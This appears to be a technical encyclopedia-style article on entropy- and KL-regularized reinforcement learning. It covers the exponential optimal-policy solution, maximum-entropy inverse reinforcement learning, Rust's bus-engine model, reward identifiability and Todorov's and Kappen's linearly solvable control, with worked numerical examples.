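# Entropy-regularized and KL-regularized reinforcement learning: history, formulations and known pathologies

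## Entropy, KL divergence and the exponential solution they share

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Entropy-regularized and KL-regularized reinforcement learning add a second term to that objective. An entropy term gives the agent extra reward for keeping its choices random, while a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term subtracts reward when the agent departs from a given way of behaving, called the reference policy. Researchers use these terms to keep an agent exploring, to limit how much one update can change it, and to keep a fine-tuned language model close to the model it started from. In the simplest case, where the agent makes a single decision, the best policy under either term weights each action by the exponential of its reward.

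### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

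A policy π assigns to each state s a probability distribution π(· | s) over actions. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ rₜ. In a finite problem, some deterministic policy always achieves this maximum. Several policies may tie for it, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

With an entropy bonus, the agent collects rₜ + α H(π(· | sₜ)) at each step instead of rₜ alone, where H is entropy and the weight α is the temperature. With a KL penalty, it collects rₜ − β KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₜ)), where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the KL coefficient. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proved that the optimal policy is unique for a broad class of regularizers, including both of these.

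### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

The Shannon entropy of a distribution q over actions is

H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a),

with 0 log 0 counted as 0 and natural logarithms throughout. It is 0 when q always picks the same action, and it reaches its largest value, log k, when q is uniform over k actions. For three actions that ceiling is about 1.10.

The KL divergence compares two distributions:

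KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_a q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)].

This is the average of the log-ratio of q to p over actions sampled from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are identical. The proof takes one line. Since log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, −KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(p/q)] ≤ E_q[p/q − 1] ≤ 0. (E_q means the average over samples from q.)

KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a reference policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and the learned policy is uniform. The reverse KL, KL(learned ‖ reference), is averaged over the learned policy's samples. It is about 0.91 here because the learned policy takes the first action a third of the time, while the reference takes it once in a hundred. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ learned), is only about 0.36. Reverse KL is infinite if the learned policy ever takes an action that the reference never takes, and forward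 KL is infinite if the learned policy never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL.

### The one-step problem

The exponential solution is easiest to see with a single decision, where there are no later states to worry about. (Over many steps, the same argument applies with future value included in place of immediate reward.) A language model's answer also fits this case if the whole answer counts as one action. The problem is to choose the distribution q that maximizes

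J(q) = E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ ref),

where ref is the reference distribution and β > 0.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve it by writing down a candidate answer and measuring how far any other q lies from it. The candidate is the target distribution

target(a) = ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_b ref(b) exp(r(b)/β).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives log target(a) = log ref(a) + r(a)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

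KL(q ‖ target) = E_q[log q − log ref] − E_q[r]/β + log Z

= KL(q ‖ ref) − E_q[r]/β + log Z.

The first two terms on the last line are −J(q)/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging,

J(q) = β [log Z − KL(q ‖ target)].

Only the KL term on the right depends on q. It is nonnegative and equals zero only when q is the target distribution, so the target is the unique maximizer and the maximum score is β log Z. The argument needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this and related results from the non-negativity of KL divergence and a single algebraic identity. The result requires only that Z be finite, which is always true with finitely many actions or with rewards bounded above.

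The identity also shows that any other q scores exactly β KL(q ‖ target) below the optimum. A real policy, such as a neural network, may be unable to represent the target. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing J over a restricted family of policies is the same as finding the member of the family with the smallest reverse KL to the target. KL-regularized training is therefore a form of distribution matching, though it is usually described as reward maximization with a penalty. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the identity to whole sampled answers.

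The formula has several names. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and in machine learning the version with a uniform reference is the softmax. Dividing the target probability of one action by that of another removes Z and makes the trade-off plain:

target(a)/target(b) = [ref(a)/ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Under the optimal KL-regularized policy, the odds of choosing one action over another are their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by e (about 2.72) for every β by which the first action's reward exceeds the second's. An action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however large its reward.

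β has the same units as reward, so its numerical value means little on its own. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β, so, as Schulman and colleagues note, one could drop the coefficient and rescale the rewards instead. The β needed to reach a given accuracy also depends on the reference. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the target should answer correctly 90% of the time. Dymetman calculates that this takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time. If the reference is right half the time, the required β is twice as large.

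Notation is a common source of error here. Some works write the formula with the inverse of the penalty coefficient. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), for example, uses η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward the uniform policy

Let the reference be uniform over k actions, so that ref(a) = 1/k. The KL divergence then becomes

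KL(q ‖ uniform) = Σ_a q(a) log [k q(a)] = log k − H(q).

Hence, for the same coefficient,

E_q[r] + α H(q) = E_q[r] − α KL(q ‖ uniform) + α log k.

The two objectives differ by the constant α log k, so the same q maximizes both. This is why Schulman and colleagues describe the KL penalty as slightly more general than the entropy bonus, which is the special case where the reference is uniform. The optimum under an entropy bonus is the softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

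The constant affects the score. With the bonus, the best achievable value is α log Σ_a exp(r(a)/α), a smooth approximation of the highest reward. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) gives the bounds on this value, which is at least the highest reward and at most that reward plus α log k, where k is the number of actions. With the KL penalty, the best value cannot exceed the highest reward. This difference is harmless in a single decision, but over many steps the agent collects the constant at each one, which matters if its actions can change when an episode ends. The equivalence also needs a finite or bounded set of actions. No uniform probability distribution exists over all real numbers, and the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the units of measurement and can be negative.

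### Three actions, two references

Suppose three actions have rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.1. The weights are proportional to e¹⁰, e⁹ and e⁰, or about 22,026, 8,103 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. The second action is less likely than the first by a factor of e because its reward is lower by β, while the third is less likely by a factor of e¹⁰ because its reward is lower by 10β.

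This policy has an expected reward of about 0.973, and its KL divergence from uniform is about 0.516, so J is roughly 0.973 − 0.052 = 0.921. Always taking the first action earns the full reward of 1.0, but its divergence is log 3, so it scores only about 0.890. The regularized optimum therefore gives up a little reward in exchange for a lower divergence. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that has the same coefficient leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises its score to about 1.031, which is above the maximum reward of 1.0.

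If the reference changes from uniform to (0.01, 0.49, 0.50) while the rewards and β stay the same, the optimal probabilities become about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.0001. The first action still has the highest reward, and its advantage over the second still multiplies the odds by e, but the second is 49 times as likely under the reference. The third action is the most likely under the reference, but its reward is so much lower that its optimal probability is almost zero. Always taking the first action would now score only about 0.54, against 0.83 for the optimum.

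The following probabilities, for the three actions in order, come from the same formula at four values of β.

| β | Uniform reference | Reference (0.01, 0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 0.998, 0.002, almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00003 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.02, 0.70, 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.345, 0.342, 0.313 | 0.011, 0.512, 0.477 |

As β goes to infinity, r(a)/β goes to zero for every action and the target approaches the reference. As β approaches zero, the target's probability concentrates on the best action, provided that action has nonzero probability under the reference. With the second reference, the first action is more probable than the second only when β is below about 0.026.

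If several actions tie for the highest reward, the small-β limit is the reference restricted to those actions and rescaled. For a uniform reference, this is an even split, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, the first three of them correct, and reference probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). The limit is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which preserves the relative probabilities of the correct outputs. Setting β to exactly zero no longer favors this distribution, because every distribution over the three correct outputs then earns the same reward, including one that always produces the same output.

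As β approaches zero, the forward KL falls to zero, but the reverse KL from the target to the limit is infinite for every β > 0, because the target leaves some probability on the two wrong outputs and the limiting distribution leaves none. For the same reason, reverse KL cannot be used to train a policy directly toward the limit if the policy gives every output some probability, as standard language models do.

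### Changing the problem or changing the path

When the reference stays fixed, as in the calculations so far, the added term generally makes the best policy for J differ from the best policy for reward alone. Geist and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus and k actions per state, the regularized optimum loses at most α log k/(1 − γ) in ordinary discounted reward. With three actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 11, compared with a discounted total of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. The actual loss may be far smaller than this worst case.

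The alternative is to measure the divergence from the previous round's policy and move the reference after each update. In the one-step problem, each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales them. After n rounds the result is the same as one round with coefficient β/n, so the KL term limits the size of each step, but its effect on the final policy fades as n grows. Starting from (0.01, 0.49, 0.50) with β = 0.1, the first action overtakes the second in the fourth round and has a probability of about 0.998 after the tenth, matching the β = 0.01 row of the table.

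This also works over many steps, at least when the agent can compute each update exactly. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between successive policies. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) showed that the exact version of TRPO converges to the optimal policy of the original, unregularized problem.

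## Origins in inverse optimal control

The one-step problem starts from a reward and finds the best policy. One line of work that led to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning instead starts from observed behavior and looks for a reward that makes it optimal. Control theorists call this the inverse problem of optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. It is useful for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify with a reward. Many rewards usually explain the same behavior, and researchers introduced entropy to choose among the possible explanations.

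### Many rewards explain the same behavior

*When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) posed the problem of finding every performance measure under which a given control law is optimal. Kalman solved it for linear systems with a quadratic loss and a single control input that depends linearly on the state, and derived explicit conditions that a control law must meet to be optimal for some such loss. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the loss may also contain products of state and control, every linear law that reacts only to the current state is optimal for some loss, so calling a controller optimal means little unless the allowed losses are also restricted.

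For Markov decision processes, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the definition of an optimal policy. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and let a₁ stand for whichever action the policy takes in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

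Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a,

where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from following the policy from s onward. Since V is a linear function of the rewards, this is a list of linear inequalities in R. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, for any policy. If some reward satisfies them, so does every positive multiple of it. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions with a heuristic, which picks the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from other policies and turns the search into a linear program.

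### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert without settling on the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

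μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the vector of discounted feature counts that the policy produces on average. A policy with the same μ as the expert earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. If the two vectors differ by a distance of at most ε and w has length at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a set of policies. In each round it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy in the set by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when the margin is at most ε. The final policy may be a mixture, which draws one policy from the set at the start and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the expert's.

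Many policies can have the same feature counts. Suppose three routes to a destination have zero, one and two left turns, and observed drivers make half a left turn per trip on average. No single route matches this average, but an even split between the first two routes does, and so does taking the first route on three trips out of four and the third on the rest. Feature matching does not favor either mixture, although they lead to different predictions about how often drivers take the second route.

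### The maximum-entropy distribution over paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among all distributions that match the data, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, because any other expresses a preference that the data do not require. When each action has a certain outcome, the problem is to choose a probability P(ζ) for every path ζ so as to maximize

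−Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1.

Here f_ζ is the vector of feature counts along the path and f̃ is the average count in the demonstrations. With a vector of multipliers θ for the first constraint and a number ν for the second, the Lagrangian is

L = −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ − f̃) + ν(Σ_ζ P(ζ) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + ν = 0, so

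P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ)/Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ).

This distribution is the exponential solution of the one-step problem, with a whole path as the action, a uniform reference and a coefficient of 1. Here, the reward θ·f_ζ comes out of the solution instead of being given in advance, and its weights θ are the multipliers that enforce the matching constraints.

To find θ, substitute the solution back into the Lagrangian, which leaves log Z(θ) − θ·f̃. Minimizing this over θ is the same as maximizing θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths. Its gradient is

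f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ,

the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the model currently expects. If drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. The function is concave, so following the gradient leads to the global maximum.

In the three-route example, the counts match when each left turn has a weight of about −0.83. The route probabilities are then 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. The entropy of this distribution is about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the even split between the first two routes and 0.56 for the mixture of the first and third.

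A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed Z backward from the destination, one intersection at a time, and then used the resulting action probabilities in a forward pass to get the expected number of visits to each road. If paths can loop any number of times, Z can be infinite even when every reward is negative, because the number of paths can grow with length faster than their weights shrink.

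### Softmax over paths and softmax over actions

Earlier probabilistic models applied the exponential to single actions, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the reward of the best path that starts with that action. Ziebart and colleagues compare this action model with their path model on a map with three routes from A to B, all with equal reward. One route leaves A separately, and the other two share a first stretch before they fork. The path model gives each route a probability of 1/3. In the action model, both choices at A have the same Q*, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The action model also gives the routes different probabilities on the return trip from B to A.

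The models differ because the action model scores each action by Q*, the value of its single best continuation, while the path model makes an action's probability proportional to the sum of exp(reward) over all its continuations. Since the shared stretch leads to two equally good routes, the path model gives it twice the weight of the separate road. The action model compares a path only with the alternatives at each fork, so the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable. The path model is also sensitive to how the map is drawn. If the separate road split into two equally good versions near B, its total share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

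### Predicting the routes of taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records collected over 12 weeks from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The model represented the road network with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They described each path with 22 features, which recorded miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. To reduce computation, they limited the model's probability distribution to a class of reasonably good paths.

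Each method predicted a route given the start and end of a test trip. The table gives the average share of the distance that matched the driver's route, the share of trips with at least a 90% match, and the average log-probability of the actual route. Maximum margin planning, one of the baselines, searches for weights that make the demonstrated paths better than all alternatives by a margin.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
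|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Softmax over actions, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure. It led the action model by only one or two percentage points in predicting a single route, but the gap in log-probability is larger in practical terms. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave the routes that drivers took nearly three times as much probability, as a geometric average. Better data on road conditions helped more than the change of model. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report that adding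 the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion brought the model to 82.6% of distance matched, with 61.0% of trips at least 90% matched.

### Random transitions

The taxi model treats every turn as having a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, a path depends on luck as well as choice. The 2008 paper handled this case by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behavior and that the normalizing constant is the same however the random outcomes fall. This gives

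P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f_ζ) Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticized the argument as heuristic. They derived the same formula without it, by minimizing the KL divergence from P to the distribution that the transition probabilities alone would give, subject to matching the features. They also found that the published algorithms only approximate the expected counts when transitions are random, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Computing the counts exactly led to better reward estimates.

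Even with a rigorous derivation, a deeper problem remains. The minimization ranges over all distributions over paths, including ones that change the environment's transition probabilities, which no policy can do. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that under this formula an unlikely transition is penalized only by the logarithm of its probability, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty and the model favors risky paths too strongly.

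### Causal entropy and the recursive value

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, held the transition probabilities fixed and let only the policy vary. They also changed which entropy to maximize. The causal entropy of a sequence of actions A given a sequence of states S is

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}),

so each action's entropy depends only on what the agent had observed when it acted.

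Ordinary conditional entropy conditions each action on all the states, including later ones. Suppose an agent chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin, and the next state shows which way it went. The conditional entropy is then zero, while the causal entropy is log 2. Another candidate is the joint entropy of states and actions, which equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximizing it would reward the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable results.

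Inverse optimal control can be posed as maximizing causal entropy subject to matching the demonstrated feature counts. Let θ be the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, and let r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a), where f(s, a) is the feature vector. The policy must then maximize the expected sum of r(s, a) + H(π(· | s)) over all steps, which is the entropy-regularized objective with a temperature of 1.

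The solution works backward from the last step, T. There the agent faces the one-step problem, so its best policy is proportional to exp(r(s, a)) and the value of the state is log Σ_a exp(r(s, a)). One step earlier, each action is worth its own reward plus the average of that value over the possible next states. This is again a one-step problem, with a different number in place of the reward. Repeating the argument gives, for every step before T,

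Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′),

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)),

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

Discounting multiplies the sum in the first line by γ. For a general temperature α, the second line becomes V = α log Σ_a exp(Q/α) and the policy becomes exp((Q − V)/α). Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum turns the recursion into ordinary value iteration. The first line averages the values of the next states, whereas the 2008 formula averages their exponentials, which gives lucky outcomes too much weight.

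If all rewards on the map with three routes are zero, the fork on the shared stretch has a value of log(1 + 1) = log 2. At A, the shared stretch is therefore worth log 2 and the separate road is worth 0. Exponentiating these values gives weights of 2 and 1, so the agent takes the shared stretch two thirds of the time. It then chooses each branch of the fork equally often, which gives each route a probability of 1/3, as before. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models always agree when the transitions and the starting state are deterministic.

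The gradient for θ is also still the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected feature counts. Gleave and Toyer show that following it maximizes a likelihood, with later actions weighted less if there is discounting. The likelihood remains well defined if a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, so later methods could learn much more flexible rewards. Feature matching no longer justifies the method in that case, although Gleave and Toyer say it still appears to work well in practice.

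Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that, among all predictors given the transition probabilities and the average feature counts, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss when predicting the next action. The earlier treatment of random transitions lacks this guarantee. They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five flawed demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. The learned controller was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly on the same data because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal.

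### The same recursion in econometrics

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, had reached this recursion 23 years earlier by assuming that a person always makes the best choice, based partly on factors the researcher can't see. The paper modeled Harold Zurcher, head of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust had ten years of monthly records and estimated the model on 104 buses.

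In the model, option i is worth u(x, i) + ε(i), where x is the mileage since the last replacement. The second term is a random shock that Zurcher sees and Rust does not, such as a driver's report that the bus is running well or a lack of free service bays. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, and that they do not affect future mileage. Zurcher always picks the better option. To an observer who cannot see the shocks, the choices are random, with probabilities

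P(i | x) = exp(Q(x, i)) / Σ_j exp(Q(x, j)),

Q(x, i) = u(x, i) + γ E[log Σ_j exp(Q(y, j)) | x, i],

where y is next month's mileage. econirl's *Bus engine replacement*, a page of software documentation, identifies this with the soft Bellman equation of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning.

The two models agree because the entropy of the choice equals the average shock of the chosen option. If each option has a fixed value plus an independent extreme-value shock with mean zero, the expected total value of the best option is the log-sum-exp of the fixed values, which is also the average fixed value of the chosen option plus the entropy of the choice. The chosen option's average shock is positive because the agent tends to choose options with favorable shocks. An observer who has only choice data therefore cannot tell whether an agent values randomness or maximizes a reward that is partly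 hidden from the observer.

Rust's estimation method resembles maximum causal entropy learning too. An inner loop solves the recursion for the current guess about costs, and an outer loop adjusts the guess to make the observed choices more likely. With mileage divided into 90 intervals, the inner loop took about a minute on an IBM PC.

### What behavior reveals about the reward

Rust could not recover some features of Zurcher's costs from his choices alone. Adding the same constant to the value of both options does not change which one Zurcher chooses, so Rust set the operating cost at zero mileage to zero. The scale of the costs was also arbitrary, so Rust set it using records of engine replacement costs, which averaged about $8,000.

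Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity the entropy assumption leaves. They suppose that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and α, and that the policy gives every action some probability. Solving the recursion for the reward gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

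They proved that every function v gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal, with v as its soft value, and that the policy is optimal for no other rewards. In a problem with n states and k actions per state, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n numbers in the reward remain free, one for each state.

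An optimal entropy-regularized policy gives much more information about the reward than Ng and Russell's inequalities do. If a policy always takes the best action, we can infer which action is best but not by how much. With entropy regularization, the log-ratio of two actions' probabilities, multiplied by α, equals the difference between the actions' Q-values. A reward of zero everywhere now fits only the uniform policy.

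The agent's behavior doesn't reveal how each Q-value divides into immediate reward and future value. Suppose that an agent in state A either stays there or goes to state B, and does each half the time, with γ = 0.9. Staying and going may have the same immediate reward, with A and B equally valuable. The same behavior would result if B were worth 10 more than A and the immediate reward for going were 9 lower than for staying. If the environment changes so that "going" now leads back to A, the agent will still be indifferent under the first reward function, but under the second, at α = 1, it will almost never choose to go. The ambiguity doesn't matter for imitating the agent in its present environment, but it can make predictions about a new one badly wrong.

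A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that observing optimal behavior for the same reward under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transitions, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this idea to two experts who share a reward but act in different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when a second environment fails to remove the ambiguity. If each environment has a non-constant function of the state, and both functions change the reward in the same way, the two policies cannot rule out the changed reward. Small differences between environments therefore help little. If the only difference is that one action in one state leads to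 D instead of E, any function v of the state with equal values at D and E remains possible, so the second environment removes at most one of the n unknowns.

Restricting the reward to a few features, as the taxi model does with its 22 weights, also narrows the choice of reward functions. But a change in the weights that adds the same amount to the reward of every path between a trip's endpoints still does not change the model's predictions for that trip.

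The result of Cao and colleagues also limits tests of the entropy assumption. In a single environment with an unrestricted reward, every policy that gives all actions some probability is optimal for some reward under the entropy-regularized objective. A demonstrator whose mistakes follow a different pattern would therefore fit just as well, but the inferred reward would be wrong. Detecting that the assumption fails requires either restricting the reward to a set of features or observing behavior in a second environment.

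## Control as a KL cost and as probabilistic inference

Researchers in inverse optimal control arrived at the entropy term while looking for rewards that explain behavior, whereas the KL term came from work on making control problems easier to solve. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov (2006) let the controller choose the next-state probabilities directly, with a KL penalty for changing them from their uncontrolled values. The solution has the same form as a Bayesian calculation, and researchers went on to treat control in general as probabilistic inference. This works without adjustment when outcomes are deterministic, but when they are random, plain inference produces an agent that takes too many risks.

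### Paying to change the transition probabilities

Control theorists usually minimize a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. In Todorov's problems each state x has a cost q(x). If the controller does nothing, the system moves according to the passive dynamics p(x′ | x). The controller can replace them with any distribution u(x′ | x) over next states, and at each step it pays

q(x) + KL(u(· | x) ‖ p(· | x)).

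The passive dynamics are therefore the reference, and the KL coefficient β is 1. The KL divergence is infinite if the controller uses a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, so the controller cannot jump straight to the goal.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that costs 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The controller can bias the coin, and its best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Ruling out heads would cost log 2, or about 0.69.

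Let v(x) be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from x until the system reaches a terminal state. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(x) = q(x) + min_u [KL(u(· | x) ‖ p(· | x)) + Σ_x′ u(x′ | x) v(x′)].

The minimization is the one-step problem again, with −v(x′) as the reward of landing in x′. The best u is therefore proportional to p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)), and the minimum is minus the logarithm of the normalizing constant:

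v(x) = q(x) − log Σ_x′ p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)).

Now let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. Changing signs and exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ_x′ p(x′ | x) z(x′).

This equation is linear in z, with coefficients that depend only on the known quantities q and p. For a general β, the same steps work with z = exp(−v/β) and q/β in place of q. An ordinary Bellman equation is not linear because the action that attains the minimum depends on the unknown v. Policy iteration, a standard method for solving it, starts with a guessed policy, then repeatedly solves a linear system to evaluate the policy and improves it. Todorov's problems require solving only one linear system.

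Consider a corridor with two rooms and an exit. From the near room, the passive dynamics lead to the exit or the far room with equal probability. From the far room, they lead to the near room or back to the far room, again with equal probability. Each step that starts in a room costs 1, and the exit is free, so its z is 1. The equations are

z_near = e⁻¹(½ + ½ z_far),

z_far = e⁻¹(½ z_near + ½ z_far).

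The solution is z_near ≈ 0.192 and z_far ≈ 0.043, which correspond to costs of about 1.65 and 3.14. Weighting the passive probabilities by z gives the optimal controller, which goes from the near room to the exit with probability 0.96 and from the far room to the near room with probability 0.82.

### What linearity makes possible

Todorov's 2009 paper used the method to find shortest paths on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes. The passive dynamics were a random walk, and each step cost 40, which made the KL costs small by comparison. Dividing the cost-to-go by 40 and rounding down gave the exact length of the shortest path from every node. The method was about five times faster than dynamic programming.

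The method can also approximate an ordinary problem with a fixed list of actions. Todorov chose q and p so that each listed action, viewed as a distribution over next states, had the same cost as in the original problem. In a machine-repair problem with 100 states and 50 time steps, the resulting policy's cost was 0.9% above the optimum, compared with 64% for a random policy. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the approximation error.

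Solutions can also be combined. Suppose several problems differ only in their final costs. If exp(−final cost) in a new problem is a weighted sum of exp(−final cost) in problems already solved, then the new z is the same weighted sum of the z functions of the solved problems. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear because it raises z(x′) to the power γ, but Todorov observed that the iterative solution still converged quickly.

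### Kappen's path integrals

Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, found the same simplification in continuous time. In one dimension, the system moves according to

dx = (b(x, t) + u) dt + dξ,

where b is the drift without control, u is the control and dξ is random noise with variance ν per unit of time. The cost per unit of time is V(x, t) + ½Ru², and there is a final cost φ(x). After inserting the best control, u = −(∂J/∂x)/R, the cost-to-go J satisfies

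−∂J/∂t = V + b ∂J/∂x − (1/2R)(∂J/∂x)² + (ν/2) ∂²J/∂x².

The squared derivative makes this equation nonlinear. Kappen removed it by writing J = −β log ψ, a substitution that goes back to Schrödinger and that Fleming brought into control theory in 1978. The control cost then contributes −(β²/2R)(∂ψ/∂x)²/ψ², and the noise contributes +(βν/2)(∂ψ/∂x)²/ψ². These cancel when β = νR, which leaves a linear equation:

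−∂ψ/∂t = −(V/β)ψ + b ∂ψ/∂x + (ν/2) ∂²ψ/∂x².

In one dimension, some β always satisfies this condition. In several dimensions, R and ν are matrices, and the control enters the dynamics through a third matrix, B. Kappen, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, shows that the squared terms cancel if and only if a single number β satisfies

ν = β B R⁻¹ Bᵀ.

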